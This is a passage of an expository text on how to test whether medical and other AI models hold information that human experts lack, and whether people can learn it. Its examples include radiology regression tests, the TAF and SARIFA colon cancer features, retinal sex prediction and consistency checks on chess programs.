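One confirmed outcome can't rule out luck, since a model that flags enough people will sometimes be right. A better test is to take many people whom the radiologist judged alike and check whether those with high model scores turn out to be ill more often. In the invented data below, a hospital has followed up 1,000 patients.

| Radiologist | Model | Patients | Ill |
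|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low score | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Normal | High score | 110 | 12 (11%) |
| Suspicious | Low score | 36 | 9 (25%) |
| Suspicious | High score | 54 | 36 (67%) |

The model's score separates patients within both of the radiologist's categories, so it contains incremental information, meaning information about the outcome that the radiologist's judgement doesn't already provide. The usual way to test this is a logistic regression:

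log odds of illness = a + b × H + c × M

H is 1 if the radiologist was suspicious, M is 1 if the model's score was high, and each is 0 otherwise. If c, the coefficient on M, is 0, the model adds nothing to the radiologist's judgement. Here a = −3.89, b = 2.79 and c = 1.79, so a high score multiplies the odds of illness by e^1.79, or about 6, whatever the radiologist thought. The general form of the hypothesis that the model adds nothing is Y ⊥ M | H, which means that the model's output doesn't help predict the outcome Y once we know the human judgement H.

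A model can pass this test and still be less accurate than the radiologist. The model in the table is correct for 85.9% of the patients, and the radiologist is correct for 92.7%. If the hospital compared only accuracy, it would reject a model that identifies 12 ill patients whom the radiologist had cleared.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for the converse question, whether human experts know something that no algorithm could learn from the recorded data. The researchers studied 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whom to admit, and a standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, was available for comparison. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or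 went home and had to return within 30 days.

| | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than both rules. To test whether the doctors still had extra information, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. If a doctor admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home without knowing anything more about them, the admitted patient should be no more likely to have needed admission. Swapping the two decisions would then reduce errors about as often as it increased them.

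Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. In the rest it would have made no difference, usually because the doctors had treated both patients the same way. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine facts, this result would be as unlikely as getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The researchers shuffled the decisions within pairs 1,000 times, and the p-value was the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can produce. The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not among the nine facts.

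Alur and colleagues note that their pairing method works poorly when there are many recorded facts, and no two X-rays have identical pixels. But the method is easy to use when testing a model against people, because human judgements usually take only a few values. Researchers can find two patients whom the radiologist rated the same, exchange their model scores and see whether the predictions get worse.

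The test can give a misleading result if the human judgement is recorded too coarsely. A radiologist who writes "normal" for two scans may be certain about one and slightly uneasy about the other. If the model gives the second scan a higher score, it will seem to add information, even though the radiologist already had that information and didn't record it. Asking radiologists for a rating from 0 to 100, or combining the judgements of several radiologists, reduces this problem.

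A positive result also doesn't show where the extra information comes from. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which used a test of this kind on college advisers, treats a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, because a nuisance variable can produce the same pattern. It recommends seeking separate evidence of how the advisers made their decisions. For a model, the nuisance variable could be the patient's age or the X-ray machine. Researchers can add these to the regression only if they recorded them.

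### When extra information changes nothing

Real information may still be useless for a particular decision. In the table of 1,000 patients, those the radiologist called normal have an average risk of 3%, and the model's score splits them into groups with risks of 2% and 11%. If the hospital offers a further scan to anyone whose risk is above 5%, the score changes the decision for 110 people. If the threshold is 15%, the score changes no decisions, because both of these groups are below it and both groups of patients the radiologist called suspicious are above it.

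Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that the value of an extra opinion equals the expected loss from sticking with the original decision after hearing it. If no possible answer would change the decision, the opinion is worth nothing, however much it improves the prediction. They tested this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists who had read 500 X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. They asked how much each radiologist added to the model, but the same reasoning applies to how much the model adds to a radiologist. The true label for each X-ray was the majority view of the other four radiologists.

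| Treat if the probability of disease is above | Combinations where the radiologist ever changed the best decision | Average correlation between added information and decision value | Most disputed tenth of cases with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 1/6 | 25 | −0.05 | 28% |
| 5/6 | 7 | −0.11 | 97% |

The radiologists' knowledge was the same in every row, and only the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake changed. At the highest threshold, the cases on which the model and the radiologist differed most were almost never worth a second opinion. A hospital with little time for review should therefore start with disputes that could change a patient's care. A researcher looking for new signs of disease, though, may learn most from disputes that have no immediate effect on care.

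### Trying to break the signal

If a model adds information, researchers should next try to make the effect disappear, for example by testing the model at new hospitals, where the earlier COVID-19 detectors failed. Performance can drop because the model relied on a shortcut or just because the machines are unfamiliar, and retraining the model on a few images from the new site can help to tell which. If performance recovers quickly, the sign may be real and only look different there, though the model could also have learned a new shortcut from those images.

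Researchers can use matching to test alternative explanations they have already thought of. They pair each patient who later became ill with one who stayed well and has the same age, hospital and type of machine. They then count the pairs in which the model gave the ill patient the higher score. Chance alone would produce about half, so 150 out of 200 pairs would be strong evidence that the model isn't relying only on age, hospital or machine. But matching on too many factors, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, can remove part of the real signal.

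Researchers can also cover part of an image and run the model again. If the score stays high with the lungs blacked out, the model is getting information from somewhere else. If it falls, the lungs may matter, or the drop may come from adding a large black shape unlike anything in the training images. Covering an equally large area elsewhere helps separate these possibilities, and DeGrave and colleagues used random patches in the same way when they tested side markers. Blacking out the lungs along their exact outline still leaves their size and shape visible.

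A control task uses the same images and training method to predict something that the images could reveal only through irrelevant cues. For example, models have "predicted" beer drinking from knee X-rays. If a network does well on the control task, its success on the real task is much weaker evidence that it found a sign of disease.

Shuffling the labels gives a more precise control. In the earlier example of portable and fixed X-ray machines, suppose researchers randomly exchange the pneumonia labels among patients who used the same machine, then train and test a network on the shuffled labels. No sign in a patient's lungs can now predict the label, but the machine still can, so the network could still reach the AUC of 0.77 that came from recognising the machine alone. If a network trained on the real labels also scores 0.77, there is no evidence that it learned anything beyond which machine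 was used. If it scores 0.90, it must have found some difference between patients on the same machine, although that could be another shortcut. Shuffling only among patients who also share the same age and sex would set a stricter baseline.

The analysis itself is worth testing on cases where it should find no decision value. Shah and colleagues simulated decisions in which the human opinion was highly informative but one safe action was always best, so the opinion's decision value was zero. Their method gave zero for every case. But in a simple version of the simulation, when they made the estimated probabilities systematically too high or too low, the method wrongly found decision value in 23% to 40% of cases. A hospital that used the method with a badly calibrated model could therefore find benefits that don't exist.

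### Checking a model against itself

When there is no outcome to wait for and nobody can judge the answer, researchers can look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules that the right answers to related questions must satisfy, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, the probability that a team wins the World Cup can't be higher than the probability that it survives the group stage. If a forecaster gives 50% for winning and 40% for surviving, at least one number is wrong.

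In general, a rule has the form "if the inputs x₁, x₂, … have some relation P, then the true answers must have some relation Q." A model f breaks the rule if P holds for the inputs but Q fails for f(x₁), f(x₂), and so on. To find violations, people need to be able to check P and Q, but they don't need to know any of the true answers.

Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect that rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. Neither can turning the board by 90 degrees if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible.

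| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

If two ratings of equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. Some failures were serious. In a position from a master-level game, the program recommended a move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but its estimate dropped to 0% after the move, which allowed White to force checkmate. So a program can be much stronger than any human player and still occasionally make a mistake that a person can prove.

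Large contradictions were rare in ordinary positions, but the researchers found up to nine times as many when they searched with an algorithm that kept altering the positions to make the contradictions worse. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The language model GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in some later years, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

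Contradictions also set a minimum for a model's error rate. Suppose researchers show a model 1,000 pairs of equivalent scans, with no scan in more than one pair, and it gives opposite answers on 60 pairs. At least 60 of the 2,000 answers, or 3%, are wrong. The real rate could be far higher, because the model may give the same wrong answer to both scans in a pair.

For the same reason, passing the checks doesn't show that a model is right. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would never break any of the rules in the table. A diagnostic model that relied on a side marker would give consistent answers as long as the marker stayed in the picture. The rule also has to be valid. Reflecting a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, so a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Safer checks for a scan include saving it in another format, comparing two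 scans from the same day, and confirming that the estimated one-year risk is no higher than the three-year risk.

### One X-ray, five tests

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has a chest X-ray before a hernia operation. The radiologist reads it as normal, but a model estimates an 8% chance that he has lung cancer and marks a spot behind the heart.

The hospital first asks three other radiologists to read the X-ray in a batch, without telling them which X-rays are disputed. All three call it normal. When they see it again with the mark, one reports a possible nodule, but the three also report nodules at 10% of the decoy marks. At that rate, at least one of the three would report a nodule at a healthy spot 27% of the time, so the review hasn't settled the dispute.

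Normally the man would have no further tests, but the hospital is offering a CT scan to a random half of the patients whom only the model flags, and he is in that half. The scan shows a small nodule at the marked spot, and a biopsy finds cancer. So the human reading of his X-ray was wrong and the model's alarm was right, though it might have been a lucky guess.

To find out, the hospital compares the patients it has scanned under the policy. Of 300 patients with a normal reading and a high score, 21 (7%) had cancer. Of 600 randomly chosen patients with a normal reading and a low score, 3 (0.5%) had cancer. The odds of cancer are therefore about 15 times as high for patients with a high score. Adjusting for age, smoking and the radiologist's confidence lowers this ratio to 6, so much of the model's apparent advantage came from recognising older patients and smokers. The remaining difference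 still matters, because the hospital offers a CT scan to anyone whose risk is above 2%.

Next the hospital tests whether the remaining effect has another explanation. It pairs each of the 21 patients with someone without cancer who was the same age, smoked as much and was X-rayed on the same machine. The model gives the patient with cancer the higher score in 17 of the 21 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 attempts. A network trained on labels shuffled among similar patients can't distinguish the members of a pair. On the man's X-ray, covering the marked spot lowers his score from 8% to 1%, while covering patches of the same size elsewhere never lowers it below 7%.

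Finally, the hospital checks the model's scores for contradictions. The man's score is 8% when the X-ray is saved in another format and 7% on a second X-ray from the same day. This consistency is only weak evidence for the model, but a score of 1% on the second X-ray would have been a reason to doubt that the model was responding to the nodule.

The hospital can now classify the dispute as an insight. The man had cancer, the model's score depended on where the cancer was growing, and similar alarms carry information that radiologists' readings don't. If his CT scan had been clear, the evidence from the other patients would have been almost the same, but his own alarm would have been an error, like 93% of the alarms in that group. If he had been among the half of patients not offered a scan, the hospital would have had to leave his case unresolved.

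## Whether people can learn to see what the model found

A hospital may have shown that a model's alarms are informative without knowing what its radiologists should look for. If people could learn to see the sign the model detects, they could check individual alarms and study the disease behind them. Researchers often start by asking which part of the image the model used.

### Heat maps and experts' marks

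A heat map colours each part of an image by how strongly it influenced a model's output. One way to score the map is to have an expert outline the region that shows the disease, then calculate how much the outlined and highlighted regions overlap. Suppose a radiologist outlines 400 pixels on an X-ray, the heat map highlights 500, and 60 pixels are in both. Together they cover 840 pixels, so intersection over union is 60/840, or about 7%.

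A score this low could mean that the map doesn't show what the model used. The map could also be accurate while the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a side marker. Or the model could be using a valid sign in a region that the expert ignores. In the Norwegian mammography study, radiologists saw nothing at half of the future tumour sites that one model had marked four years early. Those correct marks would have had zero overlap with the radiologists' outlines.

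Researchers can often tell these cases apart by covering the highlighted region and then checking the pattern in new patients.

| Reason for the low overlap | Model's output when the region is covered | Does the pattern predict the disease elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad map | Hardly changes | Unknown |
| Model relies on a shortcut | Changes a lot | Often not |
| Valid sign that experts ignore | Changes a lot | Yes |

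The covering test can mislead when several parts of the image contain the same information, because the model can still use the others when one is covered.

A high overlap can mislead too. A program that highlighted the heart on every chest X-ray, whatever the model did, would match radiologists' outlines of enlarged hearts very well, and doctors would probably find its maps convincing. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it shows what the model used. Overlap with an expert's outline measures plausibility. If a model relies on a side marker, a map that highlights the marker is implausible but faithful, and it is much more useful to the hospital than one that highlights the heart.

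Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that even a faithful map shows where the model found its information but not what that information was. If a map highlights the blood vessels in an eye, the model could be responding to their width, their colour or how often they branch.

### Tumour cells next to fat

The best example of people learning a feature from a model comes from bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a network to predict death from the cancer, using microscope slides from patients with stage II disease (grown deep into or through the bowel wall) or stage III disease (spread to nearby lymph nodes). The researchers didn't specify which tissue features the network should use. On two further groups of patients,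 its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69. Adding its score to nine standard facts, such as the patient's age and the tumour's depth, raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.73 in the first group and 0.72 in the second.

Those standard facts explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores, so most of what it had learned was something else. The researchers looked for it in four steps:

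1. They cut the slides into small square patches. A second network, trained on ordinary photographs to judge which pictures look alike, turned each patch into a list of numbers.
2. They sorted 100,000 patches into 200 groups with a method called k-means. It starts with 200 provisional centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until the groups settle.
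3. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of tumour patches that belonged to each group.
4. They fitted a weighted sum of these percentages to the first network's risk scores:

risk score ≈ a + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₂₀₀p₂₀₀

Here p₁ is the percentage of a patient's patches in group 1, and b₁ is the weight for that group. A large positive weight means patients with more of those patches tend to get higher risk scores.

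The 200 groups explained 73% of the variation in the scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60%. The method groups patches by how they look, so a pathologist can usually describe what the patches in a group have in common, and artefacts are easier to notice. One of the ten groups consisted of out-of-focus patches, and patients with more of these patches got lower risk scores in the first set, though not clearly in the second.

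The group of image patches most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. Patches in this group had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 in the next-highest group. Patches in which the tumour had invaded small vessels, a well-known warning sign, averaged 1.03. A software measurement of how much of a patient's tumour showed TAF, used alone, predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network.

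| AUC for five-year survival | First group (1,239 patients) | Second group (738 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| TAF alone | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A tumour that reaches the fat has usually grown deep, because much of the fat lies beyond the muscle of the bowel wall. Pathologists already record depth, but TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumours had the same recorded depth, which suggests that it doesn't only measure depth.

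Five of the paper's authors then tried to learn the feature. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and sorted 200 new ones. The two pathologists among them matched the software on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the other three matched it on 90.0% to 95.5%. Agreement with the software is the right measure because the software's grouping defines the feature. But it shows only that people can recognise TAF, and they could probably have learned to recognise out-of-focus patches just as well.

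### Pathologists test the feature on new patients

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, by L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, tests whether the feature is useful when people score it. Two pathologists scored 258 consecutive patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. The hazard ratios below compare each group's death rate with that of patients without TAF, after adjusting for cancer stage.

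| TAF on the slides | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 2.29 |

Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). Widespread TAF still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour grade and several other factors, with a hazard ratio of 1.79.

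Patients with TAF in only one or a few places showed no sign of extra risk. The researchers had planned to combine "several places" with "widespread" and compare those patients with everyone else. This comparison gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause, but the result for death from the cancer could have been due to chance. Only 36 patients were recorded as dying from the cancer, so the estimates in the last column are very uncertain.

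In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether TAF was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. On the full four-level scale, they agreed in 72%. That is good for a new feature. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for small-vessel invasion on ordinary slides, a feature pathologists have recorded for many years.

The pathologists in Italy used glass slides and an ordinary microscope, so they could not have relied on differences between scans, which a digital test might not have ruled out. Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, used slides from the same Austrian archive as Wulczyn and colleagues. Staff there had scanned most of the stage II slides before the stage III ones, and an early version of the metastasis model learned to tell older scans from newer ones. The team never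 found out what had changed in the images. A survival model trained on that archive might have learned the same cue, since patients with stage III cancer tend to die sooner.

### Pathologists who found it by eye

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described nearly the same thing without a model. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) presented it as a new marker in colon cancer in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland or a group of five tumour cells directly touches fat cells somewhere along the tumour's advancing edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. Checking a slide takes 22 seconds on average, according to Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024) in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*.

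The two groups later compared their features in a joint paper, *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). Two pathologists from Augsburg applied the SARIFA rule to the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published.

| Patches | Number | Meet the SARIFA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical of TAF | 25 | 25 (100%) |
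| Other patches with TAF | 150 | 92 (61%) |
| Without TAF | 125 | 0 |

SARIFA therefore looks like a stricter version of TAF. In patches with TAF but not SARIFA, a thin layer of tissue or inflammation often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus from the tumour touched the fat.

The researchers used this difference to ask whether the tumour has to touch the fat or only be near it. Among 207 patients in a public collection, 69 had SARIFA, 45 had only TAF and 93 had neither. Survival did not differ significantly between patients with only TAF and those with neither, which suggests that the tumour has to touch the fat. If so, the pathologists' rule is better than the network's grouping. But a comparison of 138 patients could easily miss a moderate difference, and patients with only TAF did seem to survive for slightly less time.

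The evidence for SARIFA itself now covers many more patients. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. Those with SARIFA died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it, after adjustment for other known factors (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies looked back at old cases, and some of the people who developed SARIFA also did the analysis.

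This convergence is stronger evidence than more agreement between similar models would be, because the network and the pathologists are likely to make mistakes for different reasons. If the network had picked up a quirk of the Austrian slides, pathologists in Augsburg would have no reason to single out the same arrangement of cells. A few memorable patients might have misled the pathologists, but that would not explain why the same arrangement came first among 200 groups of patches. A shared mistake is therefore much less probable than it would be between two radiologists who had read the same textbook.

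The argument depends on the discoveries being independent. The joint paper describes the two concepts as having arisen independently, though the dates alone don't prove it, since Martin and colleagues published five months after Wulczyn and colleagues. Märkl and colleagues describe two more teams whose models linked poor survival to fat close to the tumour, and *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* found higher risk scores in tumours with SARIFA or TAF. But Reitsam and colleagues mention a model that relied mainly on connective tissue.

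Convergence also can't rule out a cause that would mislead both sides. For example, tumours that touch fat might be the ones doctors find late. Adjusting for stage and depth addresses the most obvious version of this problem. A plausible mechanism would help too. Two genes involved in taking up and transporting fatty acids, CD36 and FABP4, are more active in tumours with either feature, so the cancer cells may be feeding on the fat they touch. Märkl and colleagues have found no link between SARIFA and obesity, and suspect that a weak immune response lets the tumour reach the fat.

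### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Anyone with a microscope can see tumour cells next to fat once they know to look. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a harder case because eye doctors looking at them can't tell men from women. Delavari and colleagues report that in 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million of these images to tell them apart, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated this. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that a later network was right on 86.5% of photographs from its own source but 78.6% of those from elsewhere. So networks can do this task, although some of their accuracy may depend on the dataset.

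Delavari and colleagues tried to find out which features such networks use. They trained a small network on 3,306 images of healthy eyes, and it had an AUC of 0.73 on new images from Vancouver and 0.66 on new images from a public collection. They then studied its heat maps, along with photographs they had altered to raise the network's estimated probability that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions had extra vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

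They treated these pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches, and tested them all on 100 images that the network had never used. Nine passed. Of those nine, five passed again on another 400 images, after a correction for the number of tests. In men, the vessel network was longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

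The second test was essential because the first had greatly exaggerated the differences. The average number of branches in men and women differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 images, but by 0.27 in the next 400.

The researchers then taught the features to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of such images. Everyone first saw 100 pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's. They then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, including 50 practice pairs with feedback, and did another 100 pairs.

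| Pairs answered correctly | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

These scores can be compared directly with a network's AUC, which is also a share of pairs ranked correctly. The share of the network's advantage over guessing that people recovered is:

share recovered = (people's score − 0.50) / (network's AUC − 0.50)

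The eye doctors recovered 70% of the small network's advantage on the Vancouver images (0.159 / 0.228). They did about as well as that network had done on the public collection. But they recovered only about a third of the advantage of the network trained by Poplin and colleagues (0.159 / 0.47 = 34%).

People may not have learned all of this from the five features. If a measurement is normally distributed and differs between men and women by d standard deviations, someone using it alone would choose correctly in Φ(d/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The five features had values of d between 0.19 and 0.30 in the second test, so each alone would give only 55% to 58% accuracy. Using all five perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent, and less in practice because four of them describe the same vessels, yet people averaged 66%. Unless the test pairs were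 unusually easy, people probably picked up other cues from the feedback on the practice pairs. A comparison group that practised with feedback but had no lesson would show how much the named features contributed.

Formulas can judge sex from fundus photographs better than people do. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined measurements chosen by clinicians, such as vessel angles and optic disc shape. In young adults, the combined measurements had an AUC of 0.78, well above the trained doctors' result but still far below 0.97.

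The eye doctors did no better than the beginners, either before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes years to master. Once researchers had identified one distinguishing feature and explained it, beginners quickly did as well as professionals, which suggests that the hard part may be finding out what to look for.

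### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. The network inside AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in these numbers, written as a list of weights v, and looked for the simplest direction that fitted one of the program's plans:

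minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to v fitting the plan

Minimising this sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so only the numbers that matter to the plan remain.

Many of these directions would correspond to ideas that people already have, so the researchers kept only those that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also tested whether another AI agent that did not know the idea could learn and use it. This test can filter out unteachable ideas before a grandmaster spends time on them.

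Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining ideas, and then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moved its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position, while AlphaZero combines them more freely.

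This experiment scores people against the model, the reverse of the usual agreement score. A higher score shows that the grandmasters had learned to predict AlphaZero's moves, which may not always be the best ones. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of the same design, occasionally blunders. In chess, researchers can easily check a move by playing out the position to see who wins. With only four players, the study also can't separate the value of the ideas from the effect of practising on similar puzzles.

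### Does a signal need an explanation before anyone relies on it?

Some people think doctors should not use a signal until someone has explained it, since it could be a shortcut that will fail without warning. Others think good results in careful tests are enough, and they often compare models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to because it worked.

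The scan-date problem partly supports both sides. Krogue and colleagues discovered it by comparing the model's output on scans from before and after a certain date, in patients whose lymph nodes were all clear. They then left the earlier scans out of the training data without learning what the model had seen in them. So testing can expose a shortcut that nobody can explain. However, that comparison works only for a variable that somebody has recorded and thought to check. Sorting the patches into groups revealed the effect of poor focus without anyone suspecting it beforehand.

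Judging models as we judge drugs would also require more evidence than their supporters may realise. Regulators normally expect randomised trials before they approve a drug, while most of the evidence for REDMOD and for the bowel cancer network comes from old cases. A tablet also contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner. Good results in one hospital may therefore not hold in another, or in the same one two years later, so anyone who relies on an unexplained signal needs to keep checking its results.

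Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explained". It can mean that people know which pattern the model uses, or that they know why the pattern predicts the outcome. TAF is explained in the first sense, but there is only a hypothesis about why contact with fat is associated with shorter survival. Doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and requiring the second kind of explanation would have kept it from patients during that time.

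Demanding the first kind is more reasonable, but the resulting loss in performance varies widely. In the two groups of bowel cancer patients, TAF alone kept 81% and 98% of the network's advantage over guessing. A doctor who used only this visible feature would lose little, provided that people can measure it as well as the software does. For retinal photographs, using only what people had learned would lose about two thirds of the best network's advantage. If the task were to detect a dangerous disease rather than a patient's sex, that would be a lot of performance to give up for an explanation.

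Philosophers have a similar dispute about science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that no satisfactory account explains how AI-based research produces shared knowledge, because the available accounts depend on trust between scientists. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that such trust doesn't require AI to be fully transparent. How transparent it must be may depend on what scientists are claiming. A trial can justify the claim that a model predicts survival, even if nobody understands the model. But the claim that contact with fat makes bowel cancer more dangerous is about the disease, and other researchers can test it only if they know what to look for.

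### When people can't learn a feature

If a lesson fails, the model may still be right. People may be unable to see the feature, or the model may be combining many weak features. Suppose men and women differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on each of 50 independent measurements. Someone using one measurement would choose correctly in 56% of man-woman pairs, which is hard to tell from guessing. A network that combined all 50 would be right in 84%. No single measurement would be worth teaching, and nobody could keep track of all 50 by eye. REDMOD's 40 texture measurements may be such a case. Most of the features that researchers extracted from the protein language model also match no annotation that a biologist could use to describe them.

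People may also fail to improve because the lesson is poor. Researchers can check this by teaching another group a sign that experts already know, with the same number of examples and amount of practice. If that group doesn't improve either, researchers can conclude little about the model's feature. If it does improve, the model's feature is probably too subtle or too complicated for people to use, and the hospital will have to judge the model by its results.

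Successfully teaching people to see a signal also doesn't prove that the signal is valid. People could quickly learn to recognise one hospital's side marker, and they would then make the same mistakes as a model that relies on it. The pathologists in Monza provided better evidence because they scored new patients without knowing who had died, and their scores still predicted survival. Nobody has yet done the same for a feature taken from REDMOD.
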